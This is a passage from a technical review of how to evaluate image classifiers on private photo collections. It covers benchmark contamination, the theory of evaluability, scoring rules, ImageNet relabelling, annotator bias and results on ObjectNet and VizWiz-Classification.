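Two searches of the same data can give very different counts. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, also searched LAION-400M for ImageNet's validation images, using a different CLIP encoder and a similar threshold. They found near-duplicates of 70 images, while the later study found near-duplicates of 2,281. The two studies roughly agree on copies within ImageNet itself, at 1,336 and 1,680 validation images. Nobody has explained the disagreement over LAION, so the share of validation images with a near-copy there could be anywhere from 0.14% to 4.6%.

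*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) shows how misleading image matches can be. The researchers searched for benchmark images among 1.85 million figures from PubMed Central, a public archive of medical papers. They set the threshold for a match so that only 1% of a sample of the archive's own figures would match anything in the rest of the archive. In SLAKE, a benchmark of questions about medical scans, this method flagged 19.8% of the images with one encoder and 4.2% with a larger one.

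Two negative controls helped interpret these figures. The method flagged none of 2,000 paintings with either encoder, but this was an easy control because paintings look nothing like X-rays. VQA-RAD, a medical benchmark whose images come from elsewhere, was a more informative control. The method flagged 4.9% of its images with the first encoder and 0.9% with the larger one, so SLAKE overlaps with the archive more than one would expect by chance.

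The researchers then inspected all 20 SLAKE images that either encoder had flagged. At most one was a true copy. The others showed the same view as their match, such as a chest X-ray from the front, but of a different patient. The overlap gave the models no detectable advantage. On questions about flagged images, two models gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability than on other questions, and two gave it a slightly lower one. Family photographs vary more than chest X-rays, so false matches should be rarer among them, but unless someone checks the matches by eye, a contamination rate still only measures how many images resemble their matches.

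When a developer keeps the training data secret, an outsider can look for contamination only in the model's behaviour. Xu and colleagues tried one test that looks for items that are unusually easy for one model compared with others, and another that looks for items that are easy for several models. Both tests also flagged BLIP-2, a general model with no known training on medical questions, so neither is reliable alone. A more useful third test checks whether a model gives a higher probability to a benchmark's text in its published order than in shuffled orders. But the test requires a model that assigns probabilities to text, so it could not reveal whether an ordinary image classifier had trained on somebody's photograph.

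### Removing near-copies and training again

The 2023 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the effect of near-copies by removing them. The team wanted to explain why CLIP does so much better than ImageNet-trained classifiers on variants of ImageNet such as ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) and ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions). Similarity to the training data looked like a good explanation, because CLIP recognised 35% of the sketches with no close counterpart in LAION and up to 69% of those with a duplicate there.

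The researchers began with a version of LAION without internal duplicates, about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, then deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to the test image. The remaining data were therefore no closer to the test images than ImageNet's own training set was. They then trained CLIP from scratch on these data. The table shows the results when they deleted images for all six test sets at once, which removed 12.4 million images.

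| Test set | Images with a near-duplicate in LAION-400M | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 70 of 50,000 | 68.7% | 68.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 24 of 10,000 | 59.7% | 58.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 5 of 7,500 | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| ObjectNet | 0 of 18,574 | 44.0% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 297 of 30,000 | 72.9% | 67.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,553 of 50,889 | 50.2% | 44.1% |

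CLIP kept most of its advantage when the team removed only the images close to ImageNet-Sketch. It scored 44.8% on the sketches, while an ImageNet-trained classifier with the same accuracy on the validation set would score roughly 14%. CLIP's lead shrank from about 36 points to 31, which is 85% of the original lead.

But the deletions had removed only the drawings closest to the test images. In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, more than ten million, were renditions such as drawings, paintings and graphics. To remove the whole style, they labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the rest of the dataset. This gave them 57 million images that were almost all photographs. They trained one CLIP model on these and another on 57 million random LAION images.

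CLIP trained without renditions scored 17.8% on tests made of renditions, while the model trained on random images scored 39.6%. On tests made of photographs, the model trained without renditions scored slightly higher, 39.7% against 37.0%. When the team replaced 13 million of its training photographs with renditions, its accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8%. Most of CLIP's ability with renditions therefore came from training on renditions, though not on copies of the test images.

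For a photo library, the results on photographs matter more than those on drawings. Near-copies and renditions made little difference to accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Copies are therefore unlikely to explain a gap of ten points or more between a public test of ordinary photographs and a private one, at least for models like these. Current models train on much larger collections, many of them secret, so this may not hold for them.

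Neither experiment removed casual snapshots while keeping professional photographs, so CLIP's results on unusual photographs may still depend on training on similar ones. Such dependence would invalidate a claim that CLIP copes with unfamiliar kinds of photograph. It would matter less to someone sorting a camera roll that resembles the snapshots on the web.

### What old test images can establish

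These experiments required access to the training data. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks what an evaluator can establish without it. In his basic setting, a trainer and an evaluator receive the same labelled sample from some distribution. The trainer can use the sample in any way to produce a model. The evaluator sees only the model's answers on the sample and must estimate its accuracy on the whole distribution.

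An evaluator usually can't tell from a classifier's answers on a sample how accurate it will be on the images users submit. Two classifiers could both be right on every image in the sample, while on all other images one is always right and the other always wrong. The evaluator sees the same answers from both, so must give both the same estimate. If images in the sample make up 40% of what users will submit, the true accuracies are 100% and 40%, and any estimate is at least 30 points off for one of the two. In general, this unavoidable error is half the probability that a user submits an image outside the sample. If users never submit an image from the sample, the error is 50 points, which the evaluator could match by estimating 50% without running the test.

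The error can be small only if a finite sample covers nearly everything that users will submit. Talwar calls distributions with this property amenable. More exactly, a distribution is amenable with parameters a₁, a₂, … if, for every number t, there is a set of at most t inputs such that

Pr(a new input is outside the set) ≤ a_t

and if a_t comes as close to zero as one likes for some t. If the i-th most common input has a probability proportional to 1/i², for example, a_t can be 1/t, so the 100 most common inputs cover at least 99% of cases. The uniform distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1 is not amenable, because any finite set of numbers has probability zero.

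Talwar proves that, leaving aside trivial cases, accurate evaluation is possible if and only if the distribution is amenable. The argument with two classifiers proves the "only if" direction. The "if" direction holds because a large enough sample from an amenable distribution contains nearly all the common inputs. The trainer may have memorised the answers to them, but this doesn't matter, because users will submit those same inputs. In his example, people often ask a transit agency's chatbot the price of a monthly pass. A memorised correct answer is as useful to them as any other, so removing the question from the test to avoid contamination would make the test worse.

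Evaluation requires more samples when the test data isn't fresh. With a fresh test set, the number of samples needed for an error of α grows as 1/α². With a sample shared with the trainer and a distribution concentrated on k inputs, it grows as k/α². The trainer can exploit the shared sample by making mistakes on inputs that are more common in the distribution than in the sample.

A photo library almost certainly falls on the bad side of this divide. Two shots almost never produce the same file, so a_t stays close to 1 for any sample that somebody could collect. The distribution is formally amenable because there are only finitely many possible digital images, but this doesn't help in practice.

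Talwar suggests that grouping images by their embeddings, for instance into one cluster per dog breed, might make their distribution amenable. A photo library has natural clusters of this kind, such as thousands of pictures of one dog on one sofa. But grouping helps only if a classifier that is right about one picture in a cluster is also right about the others, and a classifier that has memorised one picture of the dog may fail on the next.

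The theorem concerns the worst case, and Talwar describes the trainer in his proof as very adversarial. The theorem rules out a guarantee based only on a model's answers to old test images, but it does not show that real public scores are far from the truth. The retraining experiments suggest that the damage is often modest for photographs. So does the work of Recht and colleagues, who found no sign of overfitting when they replicated ImageNet's test set.

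### Fresh photographs without labels

Fresh labelled photographs remove the difficulty, and a few hundred give an estimate accurate to within about five points. Fresh unlabelled photographs are much easier to get, since people have so many on their phones. Talwar therefore also considers an evaluator who has the old labelled sample, a fresh unlabelled one, and permission to query the model further.

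Unlabelled images alone are not enough to evaluate a model, however many there are. Suppose the labelled sample is consistent with two rules for the correct labels, and the model follows one of them. The model is perfect if that rule is correct but makes mistakes if the other is. Its answers to the unlabelled images are the same either way, so they can't help the evaluator decide between the rules. The evaluator needs enough labels to do that, though the trainer may have seen those labels too.

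An evaluator with enough labels can use unlabelled images to expose memorisation if they also have a "self-corrector". A self-corrector works out what the model's answer to one input should be from its answers to other, randomly chosen inputs. The classic example uses parity functions, which indicate whether certain positions in a string of zeros and ones contain an odd number of ones. To correct the answer for a string x, the evaluator picks a random string r, gets the model's answers for r and for the combination of x and r, and adds them. For a true parity function, the sum is odd exactly when the answer for x is "odd". If the model follows a parity function on most strings, the sum is usually right even when the model's direct answer for x is wrong.

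The evaluator first compares the corrected answers with the old sample's labels, then uses the fresh images to measure how often the model's own answers differ from the corrected ones. The corrected answers come from the model's behaviour outside the old sample, so a model that has memorised that sample but follows a wrong rule on other images fails the first check.

Talwar proves this for parity functions and a few other mathematical classes, but nobody has a self-corrector for visual categories such as "teapot". One could classify several photographs of the same teapot and take the most common label, but no theorem guarantees that this label is more likely to be correct, since a classifier may mistake the teapot for a kettle from every angle. Estimating accuracy on an unlabelled photo library therefore still depends on assumptions about the classifier and the photographs.

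### Red borders, licences and hidden labels

Some public test sets are designed to stay out of training data. The best-known is ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that paid workers took of objects in their own homes. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues explain in *ObjectNet* that its licence forbids anybody to update a model's parameters on the images for any reason, and that they released no accompanying training set. They also put a red border one pixel wide around every image, so that anybody can search a training set for images with that border. Testers must remove it just before they run a model. The makers had in mind an earlier case, in which researchers found that a popular collection of bird photographs overlapped with ImageNet.

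The border can help people detect contamination but cannot prevent it. Cropping an image removes the border, and shrinking the image may blur it away. The licence restrains only people who read it, because automatic crawlers collect whatever they find. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found no near-duplicates of ObjectNet's images in LAION-400M, so ObjectNet seems to have stayed clean for some time. The border may have had little to do with this, because the photographs were new and had never been on Flickr or another public site before ObjectNet's release.

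Another safeguard is to publish the images but withhold the labels, as ImageNet's organisers did with their test set. This protects against full leakage only if the images have no informative captions elsewhere on the web. The protection also weakens over time. Talwar points out that a hidden test set can leak through intrusions or repeated measurement, since every score the organisers return reveals a little about the labels.

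Keeping the images themselves private is the strongest protection. It rules out exact copies and leaked labels, provided that the tester leaves out pictures saved from the web, which most camera rolls contain. It also makes near-copies much rarer, though a private snapshot of the Eiffel Tower will still closely resemble photos online. It doesn't prevent the model from being familiar with the style of the photos, but that familiarity is mostly a benefit for a photo library.

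### The costs of privacy

Other people cannot check a result from photographs they cannot see. Engstrom and colleagues could trace most of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 to a matching bias only because they had the photographs and could show them to new workers. If the test set had been private, the uncorrected figure would probably still stand. Wrong labels are just as hard for outsiders to find. Publishing hashes of the files would prove which photographs the tester used, but not what they show.

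Privacy also makes comparisons harder. If every tester uses a different library, a difference between two published scores may come from the libraries rather than the classifiers. An institution could keep one private collection and test everyone's models on it, but others would have to trust that institution. Talwar also suggests that only large institutions may be able to keep such a collection fresh and secure.

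The photographs may also stop being private during the test. Many of the strongest models run only on their developers' servers, so testing them means uploading the pictures. Talwar cites earlier work identifying calls to closed models as one of two main routes by which test data reach training sets, the other being web crawling. A provider may promise not to train on customers' uploads, but the tester cannot verify this. A good score from the same provider's next model is therefore weaker evidence than the first score, because that model may have been trained on the pictures. Uploading also matters to the people in the pictures, many of whom will not have agreed to it.

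Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, could in principle protect both the photographs and the model. Researchers have proposed it for testing language models, but it needs the provider's cooperation. A tester acting alone can keep the photographs on their own computer by running open-weight models there, but cannot test closed models this way.

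## What counts as a correct answer

The tester must decide which answers to accept, which is harder for a private photo library than for ImageNet. A snapshot of a kitchen may show a teapot, a toaster and a dining table, all of which are ImageNet classes, while a snapshot of a birthday party may show no objects from any ImageNet class. Scoring rules differ in how they treat such photographs, and the choice of rule can change the reported accuracy more than switching to a better classifier would.

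### Three scores for the same answers

Suppose someone tests a classifier on 100 personal photographs, of which 45 show exactly one class from the label space, 25 show several and 30 show none. The classifier predicts the right class for 36 of the 45 single-class photographs. For 20 of the 25 photographs with several classes, it predicts a class that is in the photograph, but only 12 of these predictions match the single label the tester wrote down. It cannot abstain, so it is wrong on all 30 photographs that show none of the classes.

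| Rule | Correct answers | Photographs counted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per photograph; those with no listed class count as errors | 36 + 12 = 48 | 100 | 48% |
| Any valid label; those with no listed class are left out | 36 + 20 = 56 | 70 | 80% |
| Any valid label; those with no listed class count as correct | 36 + 20 + 30 = 86 | 100 | 86% |

The highest and lowest scores are 38 points apart, although the classifier's answers are the same. Accepting any valid label accounts for 8 of those points, and the photographs with no listed class account for the other 30.

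The 48% measures how often the classifier's label would match the library owner's. The 80% measures how well the classifier names listed objects, and should be reported with a note that it applies to only 70% of the library. The 86% is hard to defend for a photo library, because it counts 30 false answers as correct. A tester could also add "none of these" to the label space, use the 30 photographs to test whether the classifier can abstain, and report that result separately.

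Kisel and colleagues used the most generous of the three rules when they relabelled part of ImageNet, because an image with no valid label has nothing to score against. The choice made little difference there, since only 4.3% of their images had no listed class. Based on their figures, GPT-4o would score 78.1% if those images counted as errors, 81.6% if they were left out and 82.4% if they counted as correct. In the photo library above, the score ranges from 56% to 86% depending on the rule.

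### Several valid labels

ImageNet gives each image one label, which often comes from the search query that found the image and may not name the most prominent object. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* reports an experiment in which annotators named every object they could find in 10,000 validation images, choosing from a short list of candidate classes. They found objects from at least two classes in 2,156 images, and in 650 of those, most annotators picked a main object other than the one in the official label. Top-1 accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower on images with several objects than on the rest, but the gap almost disappeared when naming any object in the image counted as correct. Top-5 accuracy also allows such answers, but it allows clear mistakes on images with one object too.

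Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, extended this kind of scoring to the whole validation set. They gathered proposed labels from six models, chosen so that the proposals included 97.1% of the labels that experts had given to a trial set of 256 images. They kept the original label if all six models agreed with it. For each of the other 24,889 images, five people judged whether each proposed label was present, and a statistical model combined their judgments, allowing for each person's error rate. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and the researchers discarded the 3,163 images left without a label. A model's ReaL accuracy, short for "reassessed labels", is the share of images for which its first answer is among the accepted labels.

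Among the less accurate half of the models Beyer and colleagues tested, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy, compared with only 0.51 among the more accurate half. They concluded that the best models had partly learned the quirks of ImageNet's labelling. For example, more than three quarters of the images that show a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A classifier that picked one of the valid labels at random would give the official label, "desktop computer", about 30% of the time, but two of the best models gave it 71% of the time. These models must have picked up cues to which label ImageNet would use, and those cues are of no use for classifying private photos.

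Accepting any valid label makes the score depend on how hard the annotators looked. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images and found several classes in 33.3% of them, compared with 11.0% to 21.6% in four earlier projects. The researchers first asked annotators to label every object, but the annotators zoomed in on things a few dozen pixels across that they could identify only from context. The researchers then limited the instruction to objects that stand out at first sight.

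The score depends heavily on which objects are accepted as correct. On images with several labels, EVA-02 scored 91.1% when any label counted and 58.8% when only the largest object's label did.

### Synonyms and everyday words

Some ImageNet classes are the same thing under two names, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer". Others became the same by accident. WordNet defines a "sunglass" as a lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire, but ImageNet's pictures of "sunglass" and "sunglasses" both show eyewear. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* reports pairs of classes that no model could tell apart much better than by chance. If 10 of 100 photographs show laptops, and a classifier recognises them all but picks between the two names at random, accepting only the labelled name lowers its accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

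Kisel and colleagues treated the classes in each pair on a fixed list as interchangeable. Some of these pairs differ in meaning but are hard to tell apart in a picture, such as "bookstore" and "library" or "seashore" and "lakeshore". Merging them is reasonable when the annotator has only the picture. But the owner of a photo library usually remembers whether a holiday was by the sea or by a lake, and may want to count confusing the two as an error.

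Other classes overlap in one direction only. An African elephant with tusks is also a "tusker", another ImageNet class, but a tusker may be a boar. A tester can accept "tusker" for a picture labelled "African elephant" without accepting "African elephant" for a picture labelled "tusker".

People who label their own photographs use everyday words, which often have no exact counterpart in ImageNet. For example, ImageNet has many breeds of dog but no class called "dog". It is safe to convert the classifier's answer to the everyday word, since any breed can count as "dog", but converting the everyday word to an ImageNet class adds information that nobody supplied. Gurari and Akbarian Bafghi encountered this problem when they built VizWiz-Classification (*A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, 2023). They searched the captions of 39,189 photographs for ImageNet classes. A caption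 mentioning a red rug produced the candidate label "prayer rug", and one mentioning a brown young dog produced "boxer".

The researchers then kept only categories that would be obvious to lay people, which left 15,567 candidate photographs. Annotators checked which categories each photograph showed, and the final set has 8,900 photographs and 200 categories. Class mapping therefore also filters the photographs, because annotators never see a picture whose caption doesn't mention a familiar ImageNet object. ObjectNet's makers faced a similar problem, since only 113 of its 313 classes overlap with ImageNet's.

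Broader labels also make a test easier. A classifier that constantly confuses two breeds of terrier isn't marked wrong for it if both are labelled "dog". To compare its accuracy on a photo library labelled this way with its accuracy on ImageNet, the tester has to score the ImageNet answers with the same broad labels.

### Scores under the new ImageNet labels

Kisel and colleagues relabelled the validation images for 625 of ImageNet's classes, with 50 images per class. They left out most wild animals, which are hard for non-experts to identify, but kept the dog breeds. Their annotators found exactly one listed class in 57.8% of the images, several in 37.9% and none in 4.3%. They also found that 9.5% of the images showed at least one listed class but not the one in the original label.

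| Model | How it relates to ImageNet's training labels | Accuracy on original labels | Accuracy on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Trained on them | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| DINOv3 | Uses them in a vote among similar images | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | Classifies from image-text training, without them | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| GPT-4o | Classifies from a prompt, without them | 76.4% | 82.4% |
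| Qwen3-VL | Classifies from a prompt, without them | 68.7% | 76.7% |

GPT-4o was 13.7 points behind EVA-02 under the original labels and 7.7 points behind under the corrected ones. Kisel and colleagues argue that the gap narrowed because models that depend more on ImageNet's training data gain less from corrected labels. The training labels came from much the same process as the validation labels, so they contain similar mistakes. A classifier that learned those mistakes repeats them on the validation images, which raises its score only under the original labels.

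Starting accuracy alone, without any dependence on training labels, doesn't seem to explain the pattern. A weaker model has more wrong answers that relabelling could turn into right ones, but DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 started with almost the same accuracy, and SigLIP 2 gained twice as much. EVA-02's total stayed steady because its losses and gains nearly cancelled out. It lost credit on 5.8% of the images and gained it on 5.7%, whereas GPT-4o lost credit on 3.6% and gained it on 9.6%. On images where the annotators found a single listed class that differed from the original label, GPT-4o was right 38% of the time and EVA-02 27%.

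The dependence is clearest in the 1,886 images with no listed class, where, according to the annotators, the labelled object is not in the picture. Volkov and colleagues give accuracy on the original labels with and without these images. The difference implies that EVA-02 gave the original label for about 75% of them, and GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, for about 40%. Some of the annotators' decisions may be wrong, but EVA-02 has evidently learned how ImageNet uses its class names, even where this differs from their ordinary meaning.

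Kisel and colleagues also tested the models on 159 images from four classes of the weasel family, which an expert had relabelled. GPT-4o, given the full list of classes in its prompt, rose from 64.2% to 84.3%, while EVA-02 rose from 73.6% to 80.5%. With so few images, each score has a standard error of about three points, so the test doesn't establish that GPT-4o is better at classifying these animals. It does suggest that leaving out wild animals hid some of the effect of bad labels.

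The 2026 study by Kisel and colleagues used GPT-4o rather than newer language models because technical problems with OpenAI's interface prevented a reliable test of GPT-5. Volkov and colleagues later tested GPT-5.4 on the full validation set, excluding images that had no listed class. GPT-5.4's score rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02's stayed at about 91%. GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-4o, but their scores are not comparable because the later study included the wild animals and asked for free descriptions instead of supplying the list of classes. That study appeared in August 2026 and does not cover models released since.

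Estimates of how many original labels are wrong also depend on the rules. Volkov and colleagues put the share at about 12%, including the 3.8% of images with no listed class, while *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites an estimate of about 20%.

Test sets built on ImageNet's classes have wrong labels too. Volkov and colleagues looked at images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 agree. The shared answer was wrong under the new labels for 4.7% of such images on ImageNet, and contradicted the existing label for 11.2% on ImageNetV2. Attributing the difference to bad labels gives 436 mislabelled images out of ImageNetV2's 10,000. The paper calls this a lower bound, but the estimate assumes the two models share mistakes equally often on both sets. ImageNetV2's photographs are harder, so shared mistakes may be more common there, which would make the true number of bad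 labels lower.

### Turning a chatbot's reply into a label

For multimodal language models, accuracy also depends on how the tester asks for a label and interprets the reply. Kisel and colleagues compared three protocols.

In the closed-world protocol, the prompt lists all 1,000 classes, and the model is supposed to name one. GPT-4o replied with something not on the list for 5.3% of the images, and LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, did so for 26.8%. Earlier studies counted these replies as errors. Kisel and colleagues instead turned each reply into an embedding and took the class name with the nearest embedding. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original labels from 75.4% to 76.4%, and LLaVA-OneVision's from 43.4% to 52.7%.

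This mapping usually fails to recover a correct answer. It recovered one for only 34% of GPT-4o's replies outside the list. GPT-4o gave such replies for 16.4% of images with no listed class, about three times the rate for all images. If it correctly answers "birthday candle" for a photograph that shows no listed object, the mapping replaces that answer with a wrong one. This matters more in a photo library, where many photographs may show nothing on the list.

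In the open-world protocol, the model describes the main object freely, and the tester maps every reply to a class name with a text encoder. This is closest to how people use chatbots, but the score depends heavily on the mapping. Qwen3-VL's accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 68.7% depending on the text encoder and on whether the researchers put class names into phrases before encoding them. Qwen3-VL scored slightly higher with the open-world protocol than with the closed-world protocol with mapping, while GPT-4o scored higher with the closed-world one.

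In the multiple-choice protocol, the model picks from four options, one of which is correct. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when the wrong options were random classes and 90.7% when they were classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one. With all 1,000 classes to choose from, it scored 74.7% on the same images. Multiple-choice accuracy is a poor guide to performance on a photo library, where nobody has narrowed the answer to four options.

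The order of the photographs can affect the score. Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o ten images per request. Its accuracy was 75.8% when each request mixed classes at random and 86.0% when all ten images came from one class, because the model tended to give the whole group the same label. Photo libraries contain many consecutive shots of the same thing, so a tester who submits them in groups by date may get a higher score than the model would on single photographs, or may see the same mistake repeated across a group.

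### The mistakes that remain

Some mistakes remain even when a tester accepts every valid label. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2023), Peychev, Müller and colleagues used a program to sort these mistakes across 962 models. The models are now dated, but the categories are still useful. The program first removes errors that come from overlapping classes or missing labels. It then assigns each remaining error to the least serious category that explains it.

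The most common category of error is fine-grained confusion, in which the classifier recognises the general kind of object but picks the wrong class, such as "cornet" for a French horn. The program detects these errors using 161 hand-made groups of similar classes. They accounted for up to 88% of a model's remaining errors on living things and up to 50% on man-made objects.

Another category covers objects that have no ImageNet class. In one image labelled "coral reef", the classifier responded to the fish in front of the reef. That species has no ImageNet class, so the classifier answered "rock beauty", a related fish that has one. To find such cases, the program checks whether visually similar training images belong to the same group as the classifier's answer, then uses CLIP to check whether a name outside ImageNet fits better.

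Spurious cues are features that often accompany an object without being part of it. A classifier given a photo of a ski mask and snowy mountains may answer "ski" when no skis are visible. The program attributes an error to a spurious cue if the wrong answer and a correct label often appear together in other images. By this measure, spurious cues explained up to 15% of the best models' errors on man-made objects. A much smaller category covers unusual examples of a class, such as a whistle with an odd shape. The program counts errors it cannot explain as severe failures, and their share fell as accuracy rose.

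Peychev and colleagues compared the program's results with those of an expert panel that had sorted 378 errors of one large network by hand. The panel had attributed 242 errors to fine-grained confusion, and the program put 192 of them in the same category. The panel had attributed 52 errors to spurious cues, but the program put only 7 of them in that category, so its figures for spurious cues are unreliable.

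The proportions would probably differ in a photo library. Many fine-grained errors would disappear if the owner only wanted to find "dogs" or "birds". Objects outside the vocabulary are likely to be more common, because nobody collected the photographs by searching for ImageNet's classes.

### Labels suggested by a model

People can't keep 1,000 classes in mind, so most relabelling projects show annotators suggestions from a model. Kisel and colleagues displayed a model's 20 most likely classes beside each image. They then tested whether a language model could help with difficult cases. Annotators reviewed images whose original label had been rejected in the first round. They saw the original label, the new labels, and answers from GPT-4o and SigLIP 2, in random order and without their sources. Where GPT-4o had disagreed with the new labels, the annotators adopted its answer about half the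 time, either alone or together with a first-round label. Among disputed images with one label, they decided that the first-round label was completely wrong in 50.6% of cases.

This shows that careful annotators still make many mistakes on hard images and that a model can help find them. It is less clear how many of GPT-4o's answers were right, because the annotators could see those answers when they decided. Hiding the source prevents them from deferring to an answer because it came from GPT-4o, but a plausible label may still persuade someone who would not have thought of it.

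When annotators see only the candidates that models judged correct, their labels can leave out other correct answers, a problem *ECCV Caption* (2022) calls "model bias". For example, if every model misses the toaster in a cluttered kitchen, the annotators may never consider it, and a classifier that names it would be marked wrong.

They can also lead people to accept too much. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, annotators judged one proposed label at a time, and for nearly 40% of the images they accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. They accepted far fewer when they had to choose between several labels shown together. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes a correction for this tendency. In simplified form, if a share A of annotators accept the proposed label and a share δ would have accepted it regardless, the corrected support for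 the label is

B = (A − δ) / (1 − δ)

With 80% acceptance and a δ of 20%, the corrected support is 75%. However, δ is difficult to estimate and may vary with the annotators and the task.

The largest measured effect of model suggestions on human labels comes from a study of text. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to assign themes to excerpts from community conversations. The majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when annotators worked without suggestions, and by 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels made with its suggestions. The suggestions didn't make the annotators any faster. The effect is probably smaller for photographs, because recognizing a teapot takes less interpretation than choosing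 a theme, but the right label for a straw mat that somebody sleeps on could be just as debatable.

The effort of correcting an error and the checker's attitude to AI also affect which errors get caught. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI-suggested figures from company reports in *Bias in the Loop*. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation. Bonus payments had no consistent effect.

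These findings make it risky to score a model with labels it helped produce. In the second round of Kisel and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's accuracy on the difficult images rose from 34% to 55%, though its answers had not changed. The headline figure of 82.4% is unaffected because it uses the labels from before that round. Volkov and colleagues have since begun showing annotators the language models' answers in a final check of the whole validation set, and acknowledge that these suggestions may influence the annotators.

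If the sample is only a few hundred photographs, the owner can label every one before seeing the model's answers, then review those answers and record any labels they change. Scoring the model against both sets of labels would show how much of its accuracy depends on those changes.

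## Accuracy on photographs from homes, blind photographers and poorer households

There is little published evidence on private photo libraries, so the main evidence comes from public collections of similar photographs. ObjectNet contains household objects that paid workers photographed at home. VizWiz-Classification contains pictures that blind people took to find out what was in front of them, and Dollar Street shows everyday objects in rich and poor households around the world. Classifiers trained on ImageNet typically scored 35 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet and VizWiz-Classification than on ImageNet itself. The best recent models do about as well on ObjectNet's most familiar classes as on ImageNet, but one of the strongest reaches only 62% accuracy on Dollar Street.

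### ObjectNet and the effect of clutter

ImageNet usually shows an object the right way up, from a common angle and in its normal surroundings. A classifier can therefore do well partly by recognising the surroundings, which won't help it identify a teapot on a bathroom floor. Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet to remove this help. They hired workers to photograph objects in their own homes, and told them which class of object to photograph and which randomly chosen rotation, background and viewpoint to use. ObjectNet contains 50,000 photographs in 313 classes.

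Barbu and colleagues tested six networks, released between 2012 and 2018, on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. These classes are only slightly harder than the average ImageNet class, but accuracy on ObjectNet was 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. The newer networks did better on both collections, but the gap remained large. Most of the objects in ObjectNet are centred and unobstructed, so hidden objects can't explain much of the drop. Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the random poses and places, and report that each of the three controls lowered accuracy.

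The networks had to classify whole photographs, which often showed more than the labelled object. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that ImageNet classifiers were trained on pictures of single objects, so clutter alone might account for the drop. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs from the shared classes and gave six networks only the contents of the box. Their accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points. On bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%.

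Borji's networks had scored lower on the uncropped photographs than Barbu and colleagues' had, possibly because he did not average each network's answers over several altered copies of a picture. Cropping recovered only 10 to 15 points when measured against Barbu and colleagues' results. Borji concluded that ObjectNet was still hard, because adding even 25 points to their best score would not close the gap. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports that cropping to Borji's boxes also helped a newer family of networks.

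Cropping removes other objects that the classifier might have named correctly without getting credit, makes the labelled object larger in the small square image that the network receives, and shows the classifier which object the tester has in mind. Only the first of these effects corrects an unfair score. A classifier that misses small objects has a real weakness, and nobody draws boxes on the pictures in a photo library. Borji could not separate the three effects because ObjectNet had no list of every valid label for each photograph. Clutter is normal at home, so the fairest figure for a photo library would come from whole photographs, with credit for any valid label. For the networks of that time, that figure would probably have fallen between the original scores and Borji's.

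ObjectNet is probably harder than a photo library in one respect, because few people photograph a chair lying on its back. It is also narrower. Borji points out that it has only movable indoor objects that many people own and leaves out anything very large, very small, fragile or dangerous. The workers also did not choose their subjects, whereas most people photograph things they care about.

### Photographs by blind people

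Blind people took the photographs in VizWiz-Classification to share with remote helpers, who could tell them about their surroundings. Gurari and Akbarian Bafghi had three workers check most of the 8,900 photographs for the 200 ImageNet categories, and counted a category as present if at least two workers saw it. More than a third of the photographs show several of the categories. The researchers accepted any category present as correct, so clutter should have affected these scores less than it affected ObjectNet's.

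The 100 models tested were 16 to 42 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs than on ImageNet. VOLO did best, scoring 57.2% on the new photographs and 87.0% on ImageNet. The next four models scored between 51.6% and 53.5% on the new photographs. All five date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

Five people had also noted any flaws in 7,147 of the photographs, and the researchers counted a flaw if at least two of them reported it. The last column of the table compares flawed photographs with clean ones across all 100 models, using a trend line fitted to the models' scores.

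| Flaw | Photographs | VOLO's accuracy | Typical loss across the 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ("clean") | 3,949 | 59.7% | |
| Too dark | 287 | 55.4% | 5.3 points |
| Blurred | 2,528 | 56.9% | 6.0 points |
| Badly framed | 3,755 | 54.7% | 7.5 points |
| Too bright | 320 | 53.1% | 11.1 points |
| Rotated | 1,112 | 49.6% | 14.6 points |
| Obstructed | 169 | 40.8% | 17.5 points |

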